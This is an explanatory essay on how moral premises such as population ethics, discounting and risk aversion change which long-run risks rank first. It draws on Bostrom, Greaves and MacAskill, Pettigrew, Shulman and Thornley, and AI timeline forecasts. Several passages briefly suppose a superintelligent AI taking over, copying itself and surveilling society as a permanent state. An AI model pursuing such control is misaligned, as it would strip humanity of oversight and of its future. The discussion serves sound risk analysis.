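# How present-day values shape which distant-future risks get priority

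## What it means to say that a concern about the future expresses values

Setting priorities for the distant future means deciding which long-run dangers get limited money, effort and attention. Philosophers, charities and a few university centres do this deliberately, and advanced artificial intelligence has become their main concern. Some critics suspect that this choice reflects the values of the people making it more than evidence about the future.

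A person who cares how people will live in the year 2200 could worry about many things besides AI. Birth rates may stay so low that populations shrink for generations. A government with good enough surveillance may make itself permanent. Or, without any dramatic event, people may drift over six or seven generations into caring about things we would find empty or cruel. Why worry about one of these and not another?

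An early paper, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), ranked the ways in which intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we may be living, and badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He also listed a repressive world government and the slow erosion of our core values by evolution among other risks, but left out a gradual loss of human fertility as too unlikely to end in global disaster. AI has since moved ahead of the other risks. Perhaps the evidence for it grew faster than the evidence for the rest, or perhaps the concern expresses the values of those who hold it. The second claim can mean several things.

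### The basic terms

A distant-future risk is a possible harm that would mainly affect people living generations from now, even if the event that triggers it happens soon. The term "existential risk" is narrower and covers only risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could be worth. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) revised this definition slightly, specifying that the extinction must be "premature" and that the potential is "for desirable future development".

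In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a good reason for the word "premature". Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only an early end can count as a catastrophe in a sense that matters to decisions. The word "desirable" matters more, because nobody can say whether a future has lost its potential without some view of which futures are good. Critics have criticised the definition for that reason. Bostrom had already conceded the point in 2002 for "shrieks", his term for outcomes in which an advanced civilisation arises but realises only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. He wrote that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable.

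Bostrom defined existential risk narrowly. He classed moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity as "endurable", meaning that humanity could recover from them or learn to cope, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. Both are still distant-future risks, since much of the harm would fall on people not yet alive.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument for it is that future people matter as much as present ones, there may be vastly more of them, and we can do something to make their lives go better. Strong longtermism goes further and makes the long-run future the most important feature of our choices, or, in the philosopher William MacAskill's wording, "the" key moral priority rather than "a" key moral priority. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because someone who accepts only the weaker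 view can give half her money to malaria nets with a clear conscience.

Neither version specifies which risk to work on. For that, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule narrows the choice, since a donor following it would favour work on engineered pandemics over work on recessions, for example. But it depends on whatever value judgement went into "desirable", and the donor still has to estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much her money would change the odds.

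### Three claims in one phrase

A critic who says that worry about AI "expresses values" may be describing the logic of a ranking of risks, the psychology of the people who accept that ranking, or what those people are doing when they talk about it.

A concern about the future expresses values in a logical sense, because any ranking of risks has values among its premises. Bostrom says that how serious a risk is, and even what counts as a risk, depends on an evaluation. One of his cases from 2002 shows how a change in values can reverse the verdict on an outcome while the forecast stays the same. In it, humanity passes smoothly, eighty years from now, to a flourishing civilisation of radically enhanced "posthumans". On most views this is a success. But if a large part of what makes such a world desirable is that as many people as possible who are alive today live to join it, the same passage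 becomes a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would be dead by then without a breakthrough in life extension or wide use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival).

The way to test whether a concern about the future expresses values is to keep the forecasts fixed, change the value premise, and see whether the order of priorities changes. If the order stays the same under every value that people seriously hold, the premise is harmless. Surveys of who believes what are irrelevant to this test. Suspicions about motives are also irrelevant, since a doctor who ranks threats to a patient's health relies on a value too, and people don't trust the diagnosis any less because of it.

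The psychological claim is that people's values cause them to hold the concern. Two sisters might read the same books about the future and reach different conclusions. One, who prizes intelligence above almost everything, fears superintelligent machines, while the other, who prizes family and continuity, fears population decline. If each would have reached her conclusion whatever the books contained, it came from her values, even though she credits the evidence. A survey could measure values and worries in the same people, but a correlation alone would be ambiguous, because sound reasoning from different values would also produce one. Probability estimates are a sharper test, because a person's values may properly affect how bad she thinks an outcome would be, but not how likely she thinks it is. If people with the same information but different values give different odds, something other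 than evidence is influencing their estimates. The same suspicion arises if their odds never change when new evidence comes in.

A current version of this charge concerns "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which its authors reposted in October 2026, argues that such numbers mainly "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". Its authors favour numerical forecasts in general and do not accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, but they object that these estimates lack a validated method. The lack of a validated method does not show that the estimates express values, because other things can shape them. In 2002, Bostrom described a "good-story bias", in which people who get their picture of the future from films and novels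 may overrate dangers that make good plots, such as an invasion of robot warriors, and underrate a sudden extinction that would be dull to watch. Such a bias can distort an estimate without reflecting a moral commitment.

Finally, a concern can be expressive, meaning that people voice it mainly to affirm their ideals or identity, with little regard to whether it changes the outcome. A man may sincerely sign a petition for the rights of future generations, tell his friends, feel that he has stood up for something, and never find out what became of it. Better evidence of whether his concern is expressive is whether he keeps it up in private, whether he gives money to the cause, and whether he switches to something else on learning that such petitions achieve nothing. Bostrom wrote his maxipok rule partly to counter such habits, arguing that altruism is too scarce to waste on "feel-good projects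 of suboptimal efficacy". The concern of a person who follows the rule well is far from expressive, but she still needs a value premise to follow it. Evidence for one of these claims therefore does little to support the others, and critics who shift between them overstate what their evidence shows.

### Distance of the trigger, distance of the effects

"Distant" can describe the event that starts a harm or the people who suffer it. An all-out nuclear war could begin this week but, if civilisation never recovered, do most of its damage to people who would have lived centuries later. Bostrom feared an erosion of core values that would take a very long time, but he thought near-term choices might decide whether it happens, because this kind of evolutionary race could be impossible to stop once it starts. An attack by an extraterrestrial civilisation is distant in both senses, and he was willing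 to leave it to future generations, who can do something about it if anyone can.

When an event could happen soon and only its effects are distant, a person can have reasons to act that do not depend on caring about unborn people, because the event may hurt her too. When the event itself is also distant, her reasons must come almost entirely from concern for future people, and there is less evidence to test that concern against.

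Advanced AI long looked distant in both respects, but by late 2026 its trigger is no longer clearly distant. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone (the date by which he gives it an even chance) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and stated that their forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

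The simplest model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows how to arrive at a date like 2028. It assumes that the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current factor at 2, the doubling time at five months and the factor that would mark an automated coder at 20. The factor minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives a date of about May 2028. The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are uncertain. To arrive at 2, Kokotajlo weighed, among other things, a study that found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, which its researchers thought too low, against a survey in which Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4.

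In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. This milestone differs from the automated coder because, by then, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

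Others think this goes too far. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, and that even among people who fear extreme risks from AI, most expect them in a few years, not a few months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of the alarm, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The writer Ramez Naam objects to the method in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, and that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their daily work show much less capability and slower growth than the forecasts imply.

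A broader panel gives a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): the system must be on the market, outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the tasks that can be done without a body, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance implied by their median year gives roughly a 40% unconditional chance by 2050.

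The gap between 2028 and 2050 is partly due to the different milestones, since replacing the programmers at one AI company is easier than beating good professionals at every desk job in the economy. Part of it may also come from excessive caution. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had underestimated it too. For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AI to manage software tasks of about 3.4 hours, at 80% reliability, by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. Because forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, there is reason to suspect that 2050 is too late,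 though Naam's data are a reason not to rely on benchmarks too heavily.

Even 2050 is well within the lifetimes of people now at school, so someone with no interest in the year 2200 can worry about AI for her own sake. This weakens any explanation of the worry that depends on the risk being remote, including one based on what the economist Robin Hanson calls "far mode", the abstract and idealistic way people think about distant things. But most of what a longtermist fears losing to AI still lies centuries away.

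### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

People who work on AI ethics and policy have often divided their concerns into near-term issues, such as biased algorithms, and long-term ones, such as superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that this division conflates four things. *Capabilities* is whether the issue arises from today's systems or much more advanced ones, *impacts* is whether the consequences are immediate or far in the future, *certainty* is how well people understand the problem, and *extremity* is how large the harm could be. All four are matters of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one and long-term on another. A biased algorithm already in use might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations, and researchers who equate distant impacts with advanced machines are likely to overlook it.

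Capabilities and impacts correspond closely to how distant the trigger and the effects are, but certainty and extremity are better understood as motives. Some researchers focus on AI's most extreme possible harms because so much is at stake, and others focus on present harms because they can study them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng expressed the second attitude when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

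Prunkl and Whittlestone find two sorts of disagreement beneath these motives, one over values and the other over facts. A researcher who believes that we should help the worst-off first will probably work on AI and global justice, whatever her views on certainty and extremity. A researcher who expects sudden leaps in capability will think it urgent to prepare for them, though she may share all the moral views of a colleague who doesn't expect them. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" obscure which sort of disagreement people are having, so they argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed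 about how important it was to start work on the problem now and whether such work could achieve anything.

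## How value judgements enter the ranking of future risks

Donors who compare actions against future risks usually multiply how far each action lowers the probability of a disaster by how much the world would lose if the disaster happened:

*value of an action = fall in probability × loss averted*

If the actions differ in cost, analysts also divide by cost. The result is an expected value, an average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

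How far an action lowers the probability of a disaster is a question of fact, even if the answer is very uncertain. The size of the loss is partly factual too, since it depends on how many people the disaster would kill, how many others would have been born later, and how well they would have lived. But a donor can't turn those forecasts into one number without judging whether the world loses anything when a happy person is never born, whether a death in 2200 matters less than a death today, and how bad a poor future is compared with no future at all. Her attitude to risk also matters, because a cautious person may not want to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss and treat the product like any other number.

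### The same facts, three different leaders

Suppose a donor can afford one of three actions that cost the same. Action A lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 1,000,000. Action B lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 100,000; the disaster would kill 2 billion people, but civilisation would recover. Action C lowers the chance of a permanent political order by 1 in 1,000,000; that order would halve everyone's welfare. There are 8 billion people now and 100 million births a year. If nothing goes wrong, births will continue at that rate for 100 million years, so 10^16 people will live in the future. Losses are counted in lives at normal welfare, so halving the welfare of two people counts the same as losing one life.

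Total utilitarians add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and on this "total view" a happy life that never begins is a loss like any other. Extinction would mean the loss of about 10^16 lives, a total that the 8 billion people alive now hardly affect, so a one-in-a-million cut in its probability is worth 10^10 lives. C's permanent order would be half as great a loss, so a one-in-a-million chance of preventing it is worth 5 × 10^9 lives. B is worth 2 billion divided by 100,000, or 20,000 lives.

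If the donor counts only people alive now, extinction means the loss of 8 billion lives. A is then worth 8,000 lives and C is worth 4,000, while B is still worth 20,000.

Many people hold a view somewhere between these. They see no gain in creating happy people, but they want whoever exists to live well. For them, the only loss from extinction is the 8 billion lives it would end, so A is again worth 8,000. Under C's permanent order, however, the 10^16 future people still exist but live half as well as they might have, so C is worth about 5 × 10^9.

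Finally, suppose the donor holds the total view but gives each year's births 1% less weight than the previous year's. All future births then count as 100 million divided by 0.01, or 10 billion lives. Adding the present population brings the loss from extinction to 18 billion lives, so A is worth 18,000 and C is worth 9,000.

| Value premise | A: extinction | B: recoverable disaster | C: permanent bad order | Leader |
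|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10^10 | 20,000 | 5 × 10^9 | A |
| Only people alive now | 8,000 | 20,000 | 4,000 | B |
| Adding people is neutral | 8,000 | 20,000 | 5 × 10^9 | C |
| Total view, 1% yearly discount | 18,000 | 20,000 | 9,000 | B |

Each of the three actions ranks first in at least one row, even though the probabilities and forecasts are the same in every row. A ranking logically depends on values if it can change while the probabilities and forecasts stay fixed, so this ranking clearly does.

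Better evidence could still change the order where the gaps are small. On the total view, A leads C only by a factor of two, so a donor who decided that C was slightly more than twice as effective as she had thought would switch to C. If only people alive now count, all three actions lie within a factor of five. But on the total view, A scores half a million times as high as B, and small corrections to the forecasts won't close that gap.

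A large correction to a forecast might change the ranking. B scores so low on the total view because of a forecast that humanity would recover from the disaster. If one such disaster in a thousand led to extinction instead, B would be worth an extra 100 million lives. If one in ten did, B would match A.

The ranking in the discounted row changes much more easily. A overtakes B at any yearly discount rate below about 0.83%, and at 0.5% A is worth 28,000. Two donors could agree on every fact, and agree that the future matters somewhat less than the present, but still disagree about which disaster to prevent because one discounts at 1% and the other at 0.5%.

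C's score depends on how bad the permanent order would be. An order that halved people's welfare would leave their lives worth living. If it made every life as bad as a normal life is good, each person would lose twice the welfare of a normal life, and C would score 2 × 10^10, twice as much as A even on the total view. So a donor who fears a terrible future more than an empty one should put C first, whatever she thinks about the value of adding people.

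### Other ways to count people who might never exist

The total view implies that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. Philosophers call this unwelcome implication the Repugnant Conclusion. Some avoid it with a "critical level" of welfare, which an extra life must exceed to make the world better. If normal welfare is 1 and the critical level is *c*, each future person who is never born is a loss of 1 − *c*, while halving a person's welfare is still a loss of one half. A therefore ranks above C only if the critical level is below half of normal welfare, and the donor cannot settle whether it is by researching the probabilities.

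Others judge a world by average rather than total welfare. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, illustrate the difference with 10 billion people who each have welfare 1. We could raise everyone's welfare to 2 or create some number of extra people with welfare 1.5. Creating the extra people is better on the total view if there are enough of them, but raising everyone to 2 is always better on the average view, because the extra people could never bring the average above 1.5. Average utilitarianism therefore seems to rule out any argument that relies on the sheer number of future people.

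Tarsney and Thomas think this appearance is misleading, because the average must also include everyone our choice doesn't affect, such as past people and animals, and perhaps aliens on distant planets. Suppose this background population has *N* members with average welfare *z*, and we add *n* people with welfare *w*. The average rises by *n*(*w* − *z*)/(*N* + *n*). If *N* is much larger than *n*, this is close to *n*(*w* − *z*)/*N*, which is proportional to the number of people added. Average utilitarians will then rank outcomes almost as if they accepted a critical level equal to the background's average welfare, so extinction can matter a great deal to them.

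This result makes the case for preventing extinction less dependent on the total view, but the case still depends on value judgements. At any time in its recent history, the Earth has held trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. The effect is weaker for someone who thinks animals count for little, because her background population is much smaller. Whether extra humans raise the average also depends on how good the lives in the background population are.

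### Greaves and MacAskill's case, premise by premise

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future dominate in the most important decisions people face today, such as how to spend money for the general good or which career to choose. They define the far future as everything more than about a hundred years from now. They claim that any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and produces most of its benefits then. They do not claim that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms.

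One premise is that the expected number of future lives is vast. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammalian species, with 10 billion lives per century, it has about 10^14 lives ahead. If people settle the Milky Way, the figure could reach 10^36 without digital minds and 10^45 with them. Greaves and MacAskill use 10^24 as their main estimate of the expected number, 10^18 as a low estimate, and 10^14 as a "restricted" estimate for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital minds. Scenarios with very many lives dominate the expected number even when they are improbable. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to it, while a 50% chance that there are no future people only halves it.

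Ranking future risks also requires a moral premise about time. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state the premise that the moral importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens.

A third premise is that we can predictably affect the far future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the long-run effects of many decisions are impossible to predict. They answer with the idea of a persistent state, a condition that the world tends to stay in for a very long time once it gets there. Extinction is one, since humans wouldn't evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI might be another, because it could copy itself indefinitely and watch every part of society. If we can now shift the odds between two persistent states, one better than the other, the effect of our action won't fade.

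Their last step is a comparison of costs. For the near future they use bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future they estimate what the same $100 would achieve in three areas, counting the prevention of an AI catastrophe as equivalent to saving lives:

| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
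| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three beat bednets on the main and low estimates. On the restricted estimate only AI does, although pandemic work comes close. The AI row also has the least evidence behind it, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that none of it is hard quantitative evidence. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they consider very conservative, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. These probabilities are open to doubt, but the argument's moral assumptions are separate from them.

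Greaves and MacAskill assume total utilitarianism for convenience, but conclude that they can drop the total view because of AI. If adding happy people has no value, extinction may be bad only for those it kills, and the case for deflecting asteroids becomes much weaker. But in many AI scenarios a huge population exists either way and only its quality of life differs, as with Action C in the example. Working on AI also makes sense to a pessimist who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, because she has reason to improve such a future even though she has no reason to prolong it.

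The argument also shows that a longtermist's views about population ethics affect which risk she should work on, and that people with quite different views can agree on prioritising AI. This gives a reason for AI's prominence that doesn't depend on any single moral theory, though it does need some moral assumptions. After an AI takeover, the vast future population might consist almost entirely of AIs. If AIs can have lives that matter, the takeover is like Action C's permanent order. If they can't, and no humans survive, the takeover amounts to extinction, and people who see no value in adding lives have much less reason to prevent it. On some narrower moral views, we cannot compare two futures at all if different people live in them, and Greaves and MacAskill reject these views as implausible for that reason.

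Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" fails with even a modest rate of pure time preference, which gives people's welfare less weight just because it comes later. They say that moral philosophers almost universally reject such a preference. Economists are more divided. In a survey of academics who specialise in discounting, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

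So far the argument is about which outcomes are better, and a person might accept it without feeling obliged to act on it. Greaves and MacAskill add that when the stakes are very high, and acting would require neither a serious wrong nor a great personal sacrifice, we ought to choose something close to the best option. To the objection that tiny benefits to each of an enormous number of people can't add up to a duty, they reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would also have made only a tiny difference to any one person, yet may have been obliged to fight. They admit in a note that their examples don't involve giving up the chance to save many identifiable people, as a donor does when she moves money away from bednets.

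Greaves and Tarsney (2023) observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument concerns only a small set of risks and choices. Even if every premise holds, a person who worries about low birth rates or slow changes in moral values would have to show separately that those lead to persistent states and that somebody can do something about them at a reasonable cost.

### How attitudes to risk can reverse the ranking

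Ranking options by expected value can favour a tiny chance of a huge benefit over a smaller benefit that is certain. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18) people saves a thousand times as many people in expectation as saving a thousand for certain, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles when the prize is big enough, and Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

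They have two answers. First, a theory that avoids fanaticism has to be oddly timid somewhere. In a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize, at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in the chance of winning. Second, they doubt that the probabilities are small enough to cause trouble. By their estimate, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear cycle helmets against smaller risks. This second answer works better for governments than for individuals. At the same rate, one person's gift of $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and people rarely base everyday decisions on odds that small.

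Greaves and MacAskill think that ordinary risk aversion strengthens their case, because the actions they recommend make catastrophes less likely. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Pettigrew considers a long future full of misery worse than extinction, and preventing extinction also makes that future slightly more likely.

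Pettigrew's argument uses a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In standard theory, the weight on each outcome is its probability. Buchak represents a person's attitude to risk as a function *R*, which rises from 0 to 1. The weight on an outcome is then *R*(the chance of doing at least that well) minus *R*(the chance of doing better). If *R*(*x*) = *x*, her rule gives the same answers as standard theory. If *R*(*x*) = *x^k* with *k* greater than 1, bad outcomes gain weight and good ones lose it. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems reasonable, and Buchak's rule permits it if *R*(½) is below 0.49.

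Pettigrew then describes four possible futures, measuring their value in years of extremely happy human life:

- a long happy future, worth 10^19, with a probability of 1 in 100,000
- a long mediocre future or a shorter happy one, worth 10^11, which takes up nearly all the remaining probability
- extinction within a century, worth 10^4, with a probability of 1 in 100
- a long miserable future, worth −10^19, with a probability of 1 in 10 million

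A gift to an imaginary charity, the Happy Future Fund, lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion. A gift to the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, does the reverse. The gift to the Happy Future Fund has a much higher expected value, adding about a billion happy years, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

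Now let *k* be 1.5, a moderate aversion to risk at which the birdwatcher would value an even chance of 100 species about as highly as 35 for certain. The weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, and the weight on the miserable future rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future now has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

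Pettigrew also argues that this might apply even to donors who don't mind risk. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers, who has to decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous section. He thinks she should turn back if three of the eight would rather do so than risk serious injury, even though the other five would go on. In his view, someone who chooses for others, and might harm them, should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, and future people probably will be too, so a donor acting for them should also be cautious.

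Pettigrew considers several replies. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't change his conclusion, because they could suffer in a bad future just as they could flourish in a good one. Art, science and other achievements might change it, since they would add value to a happy future without making a miserable one any worse, but at *k* = 1.5 they would have to raise the happy future's value about two and a half times. Another reply is that humanity's existence is good in itself. Pettigrew answers that humanity is valuable for what it can do, and in the miserable future it does none of those things. We might also owe it to past generations to carry on, but they presumably didn't hope for a miserable future. His conclusion also holds if extinction is more likely than he assumed, or if donations have a larger or smaller effect.

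He makes a more important concession about charities that also try to improve the future, if there is one. If both charities spend part of their money on this, a small improvement is enough to put the Happy Future Fund ahead again at *k* = 1.5, though more cautious donors would need a much larger one. A risk-averse longtermist can therefore avoid his conclusion by working more on improving the future and less on whether there is one.

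Pettigrew's results depend on the shape of the risk function, a weakness he doesn't discuss. He tests them with powers of *x*, which drastically shrink very small probabilities. If a birdwatcher's function were *R*(*x*) = (*x* + *x*²)/2 instead, she would value the even chance of 100 species at 37.5, so she would be about as cautious as before in ordinary life. But the weight on the happy future would be about 1 in 200,000, over thirty times the weight on the miserable one, and the Happy Future Fund would again be the best choice. We can't tell from choices about birds and holidays which function a person should use for a probability of 1 in 100,000, and here the function determines whether extinction is something to prevent or to bring about. Pettigrew doesn't advise anyone to hasten extinction. He says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw, and hopes readers will think harder about risk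 in moral decisions.

### Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis make these disagreements unimportant?

Many of these value judgements would matter less if people who care only about the living already had good reason to prevent the same disasters. Shulman and Thornley argue that they do, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

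Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they focus on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 5% for full-scale nuclear war, 3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 10% for existential catastrophe from AI. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine of the world's people. Allowing for those who die of other causes first, an American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

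Shulman and Thornley propose measures that include better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, monitoring waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume the measures lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save an expected 181,500 American lives. US agencies already put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per life, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year over the full ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if only those people are counted.

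These assumptions are mostly cautious. With figures the authors consider more realistic ($11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points), the benefits exceed the costs by more than twenty to one. On the cautious figures, the programme still breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. The main uncertainty is whether it would do that much, and the authors rely on judgement to decide. They ask us to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence about our own, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

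Ord's 10% for AI is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which could include a permanent loss of human control that kills few people. Shulman and Thornley, however, treat all of it as the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people. If we leave AI out, the risk from war and pandemics is about 8% per century, or 0.8% per decade. That is still far more than the programme has to remove to pay for itself, so the case for spending more still holds, but it then rests mainly on the risks from war and pandemics.

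The argument therefore works for disasters that could soon kill a large share of the people now alive. A longtermist and someone who cares only about her own family can support the same budget for preventing them. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should also want a democracy to choose policies that pass ordinary cost-benefit tests. They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as trying to minimise it whatever the sacrifice. A government that tried to do the latter might have to cut Social Security and medical care, hold back useful technologies and build sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it.

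"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" accepts that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would leave out some measures that longtermists favour. Refuges designed to help survivors rebuild civilisation do little for people alive today, so the paper calls them "pure longtermist goods" and argues that governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay. Longtermists can try to persuade people to pay more, and the public's values would then decide the amount.

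The calculation is also of little use for disasters that kill few people or come late. A permanent dictatorship that does not kill its subjects, a slow decline in births and a gradual loss of the values we care about all add little or nothing to a count of deaths in the next ten years. Discounting gives later harms less weight. At 7% a year, a death a century from now counts for less than an eight-hundredth of a death today, and even at 2%, about a seventh.

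The calculation also gives no extra weight to extinction. A war that kills 5 billion people has the same toll in American lives over the decade whether or not the survivors can ever rebuild. In the worked example, a donor who counts only the living ranks the recoverable disaster first, extinction well behind it, and the permanent bad order last. She can agree with a longtermist that governments should spend far more on all three and still disagree about which should get the next dollar.

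## Whether thinking about distant events brings out ideals

A donor can state the values behind her ranking of risks so that others can dispute them, but Robin Hanson suspects that values also influence her in a way she doesn't notice. He thinks people picture distant things abstractly, and that abstract thinking brings out their ideals and hides practical detail. If he is right, someone's worries about the year 2200 may reveal more about what she admires than about what will happen or what she intends to do.

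Hanson takes the psychology from construal level theory, which Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. The theory holds that our mental picture of something, or construal, becomes more abstract as the thing becomes more distant. Distance here covers time, space, how different another person is from us, and how unlikely an event is. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a friend's wedding. A year before the wedding, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from her hotel to the ceremony.

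Hanson's argument that distant events bring out ideals requires two steps. Distance has to make people think abstractly, and abstract thinking has to bring out their ideals. On the second step, Hanson's Overcoming Bias blog post *Far Idealism Puzzles* quotes a psychological study which found that people are more likely to judge and act in line with their values when they think abstractly about what they are doing. Eyal and colleagues reported in 2009 that the number of hours people would volunteer depended on whether the work was in the near or the distant future, and psychologists explained such results by how abstractly people were thinking.

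### The evidence that distance makes thinking abstract

Liberman and Trope tested the first step in 1998 with 32 people. They gave each of 19 everyday activities a concrete and an abstract description, so that locking a door could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined doing the activities next year chose more abstract descriptions than people who imagined doing them tomorrow. The difference was large, at 0.92 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the next-year group would have chosen more abstract descriptions than about 82% of the tomorrow group.

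In 2006 Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine moving to an apartment either 3 miles or 3,000 miles away, near Los Angeles. The difference was 0.55. Both estimates were very imprecise because few people took part. The 95% confidence interval for the 1998 result runs from 0.18 to 1.66.

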